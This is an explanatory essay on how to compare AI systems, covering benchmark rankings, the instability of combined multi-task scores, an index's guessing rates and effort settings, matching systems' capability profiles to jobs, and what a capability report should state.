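*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense and not in another. That seems right, but the answer is clearer once the reference is specified. The best systems have clearly reached the level of an ordinary adult in a written conversation or an exam, and on most academic subjects they have gone far beyond it. Chen and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that these systems match everything an ordinary adult can do or learn to do, including physical work and a job learned over several years, because most of that evidence comes from tasks that fit into a text window.

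## Comparing AI systems with one another

Someone choosing an AI system usually wants to know which of two systems is better, not how either compares with people. Strictly speaking, "model X beats model Y" describes only their performance on one test. The result is more useful if X will also beat Y on other tasks, and there is good evidence that this is often the case for programs that recognise images.

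### Rankings and scores

Machine-learning researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another. Statisticians advise keeping the test set locked away, because researchers who repeatedly see their scores on it can tune their models to its quirks. Researchers instead put their test sets online and competed on the same ones for years. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to the Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that models keep their ranking on new data even though their scores change.

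In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether programs that name the object in a photograph do as well on new photographs as on those in the ImageNet benchmark. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and had workers label them under the original instructions. The programs' accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

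| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank | Extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 0.6 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 | 0.6 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 | 0.5 |

The changes at the top of the ranking mean little, because those models had been within half a point of each other, and chance alone can move a score on 10,000 photographs by about a point.

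Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores were lower because the new test was a little harder. They could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new photographs. If the scores had fallen because researchers had tuned their models to the old photographs, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the oldest ones.

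The last column, which is not in their paper, supports this. It converts each drop in accuracy into units of difficulty, using the logistic formula with a slope of 1. The new photographs are 0.5 to 0.6 units harder for every model in the table, from the worst to the best, as we would expect if both tests measured the same ability.

Hardt also cites a more extreme test, in which researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

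This is strong evidence about designs that learn from the same data, but companies train language models on different data and seldom disclose all of it. A weaker model can score higher because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. That makes the comparison fairer, but it shows which model does best after equal preparation. A buyer who plans to use the models as they come may care more about their scores without the extra training.

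### Making one order out of many tests

Language models can attempt almost any task, so testers often combine many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Elections have a well-known problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. When there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings into one consistent order can meet all of these requirements:

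- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If X is ahead of Y on every task, X finishes ahead of Y.
- No single task decides the whole order.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third model can't change it.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against all other models across all tasks. This rule violates the last requirement. In one example, Zhang and Hardt compare three models on nine tasks, then add a fourth model, S.

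| Number of tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. After S joins, Q has 19 wins out of 27 and P has 16. Q now leads, although P, Q and R are in the same order as before on every task.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because a new model doesn't change anyone else's average. But it gives more influence to tasks with a wider spread of scores. Suppose X scores 90% and 60% on two tasks of yes-or-no questions, and Y scores 70% and 75%. X leads by 75% to 72.5%. If half of the first task's answer key is then replaced with random answers, scores on that task move towards 50%, with X falling to 70% and Y to 60%. X is still ahead on the first task and behind on the second, but Y now leads overall by 67.5% to 65%.

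Zhang and Hardt used changes like these to measure how stable real benchmarks are. They searched by computer for the combination of random answers that would disturb the ranking most, and found that the more the models' order varied from task to task, the less stable the overall ranking was. Across benchmarks that average scores, the correlation was 0.96. The worst changes reversed 12% of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, where the order was mostly similar across its eight language tasks, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it often differed across the six tasks.

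These are worst cases, since the computer could randomise almost all of an answer key. When it had to leave at least half of each key intact, it could reverse only 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A benchmark can also be perfectly stable but useless, since a hundred copies of one task would all rank the models the same way. The trade-off matters most when models are closely matched, because a model that is ahead on nearly every task will stay ahead however testers combine the results.

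Combining accuracy with other qualities makes a consistent order even harder to find. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 was more accurate and briefer than Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster and briefer than GPT-4. Each model beat one of the others on two of the three measures, but these results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The researchers searched other combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

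But cycles can't occur if, for example, the models can be ordered so that every measure has a single peak and falls away on either side of it. If the models are ordered by size, speed might peak at one end and accuracy at the other. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tried. Testers can check for this condition before they publish a single ranking.

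### A reversal among current systems

The firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into an index of general capability. One of them tests models on factual questions and also measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. The other questions in that group are those the model declined to answer or answered only partly right.

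In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on the general index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The guessing rates below for the Claude and Gemini models date from October, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared.

| Model | Effort setting | General index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | about 62 | 59% |
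| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 50 | 4% |

Of these five models, GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest on the index but is the worst at abstaining on questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon scores lowest on the index and is the best at abstaining.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Each model in the table ran at its top setting, but "max" from one company may not mean more work than "high" from another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the index, Argon at high effort wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task, while GPT-6 Astra at max effort wrote 27,000.

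A model could achieve a low guessing rate by refusing nearly every question, which would make it a poor source of facts. So Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions. Carbon scores 54 and Opus 5.5 scores 48. These scores and the guessing rates imply that Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for a pharmacist.

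The general index has to use the same weights for everyone. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), avoiding guesses counts for 5% of the current version. If the index is a plain weighted average, raising that weight to about 9% would give Carbon the same score as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Changes to the index have already reversed the ranking of two models. In September, Argon led GPT-6.1 Sol by 53 to 52. In October, a new version of the index put Sol ahead by 55 to 50, with both models at the same effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 for that model in early September. Astra then scored 53 at the end of the month and 57 in October, each time on a different version. Anyone comparing these scores directly would have thought the model was getting worse and then better.

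A newer version of a model may not be better at everything. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points over GPT-6.1 Sol on the general index but lost three on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. For work that depends on knowledge, the firm's *AA-Omniscience* recommends choosing a model by the demands of the job rather than by its general performance.

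### Matching systems to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing AI systems. Following ADeLe's approach, the researchers wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, such as planning, working memory and recognising emotions. A question is at level 0 if it doesn't require the capability, at level 1 if most adults could meet the demand, and at level 5 if only a small minority could. Two AI models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the ratings disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because many questions demanded several of them together.

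The next step is to infer a system's profile from the questions it gets right and wrong. For each capability that a question requires, the margin m is the system's level minus the level demanded. The model combines the margins like this:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−m)), and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the chance of success, and α is a constant. The term e^(−m) grows quickly as m falls below zero, so a shortfall in one capability counts for more than an equal surplus in another. The rule therefore falls between using only the weaker capability and averaging the two. If α is 0, a system two levels above one demand and two levels below another has a 21% chance of success.

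To compare systems, α has to be the same for all of them. Raising every capability of a system by one level and lowering its α by one would leave all the predictions unchanged. If each system had its own α, researchers could therefore tell from the data what a system is relatively good at, but not whether it is better than another. Prunty and colleagues confirmed this with 20 simulated systems whose true profiles they knew. The estimated overall levels correlated with the true ones at 0.12 when each system had its own α, and at 0.98 when they shared one. The simulated systems followed the researchers' own formula, so this result doesn't show that real systems follow it.

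To find out what jobs require, the researchers asked 410 employees to pick their five most important activities from a list of 18. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five capabilities that an imaginary robot helper would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its capabilities, weighted by these points.

The six AI systems in the study, from Google and OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The other systems ranked slightly differently for social activities, where GPT-4o mini did relatively well at building rapport.

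An employer choosing among these six would therefore have chosen equally well with a single ranking. This was partly because employees gave similar weights to most activities. The result also depended on which systems were tested, since the three from OpenAI were all small versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead in planning. The study tested the systems without the tools that many workplaces would give them.

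A more basic limitation is that the points measure how important a capability is to a job rather than how much of it the job demands. Language may be the most important capability for a receptionist, but the job may require only a moderate level of it, which every candidate system exceeds. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show which system fits an activity better, but not how likely that system is to succeed. Predicting success requires rating the job on the same scale as the system.

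To illustrate what such ratings would add, suppose system A has knowledge at level 6 and planning at level 4, while system B has knowledge at level 3 and planning at level 5. The two jobs are answering questions about medicines and scheduling building work. The example assumes that a system's chance of success at a job depends only on the ability with the smaller margin over the job's demand, and it uses the logistic formula with a slope of 1.

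| Job | Knowledge demanded | Planning demanded | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine questions | 4 | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Scheduling | 2 | 4 | 50% | 73% |

A has a higher average level than B, 5 versus 4, and is a much better choice for the medicine questions. But B is better at scheduling, because the extra knowledge A has doesn't help there and A's planning ability only just meets the demand.

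### What a report of capability should state

A report that one AI system is a better scheduler than another should first state what the test demanded. As Prunty and colleagues note, knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts tells us little unless we also know how high the bars were.

The report should then give the success rate at each level of demand, because a single average can hide a change of leader. If the scheduling tasks keep their knowledge demand of 2 but vary in how much planning they require, the two systems compare like this:

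| Planning demanded | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| B succeeds | 73% | 73% | 73% | 50% |

System A is better at simple schedules, and system B is better at complicated ones. B's success rate stays flat at first because its limited knowledge holds it back more than its planning does. A company could use this table to send each schedule to the right system, which it couldn't do with only the average success rate of each system.

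A report of test results should state the time limits and tools, because they can change a result as much as a new model does, as the memory features did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. It should also give the effort setting and, if possible, the amount of computing used, since names like "max" aren't comparable between companies.

Cost can matter more than a small difference in score. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the general index at about 15% of the cost per task. The report should date its prices, because they change even when the model doesn't. In September, Argon cost $1.99 per task with a launch discount and $3.98 without it.

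The number of attempts can reverse a comparison. On schedules that demand planning at level 4, A succeeds half the time and B 73% of the time. If A gets four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, which is higher than B's chance with one attempt. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the good schedule among the four, and they help less if A tends to fail on the same schedules every time. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts each system had and who or what picked the best one.

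A report that gives a rank or rating has to name the comparison group and the date. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, adding a weak model, Llama-2, to a ranking on history questions moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had outranked. The ranking averaged each model's places for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. If the comparison is with people, readers need to know who those people were and whether they worked under the same conditions as the AI system.

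Finally, the report should say whether anyone chose the test with a particular system in mind. A test that keeps only the questions one model fails will make that model look worse than other models, and a developer who picks which results to publish can make its own model look better. Readers also need to know whether developers could have seen the questions. To check whether publishing some of its factual questions had helped developers, Artificial Analysis compared scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was only 0.2 points, so publication doesn't seem to have helped much.
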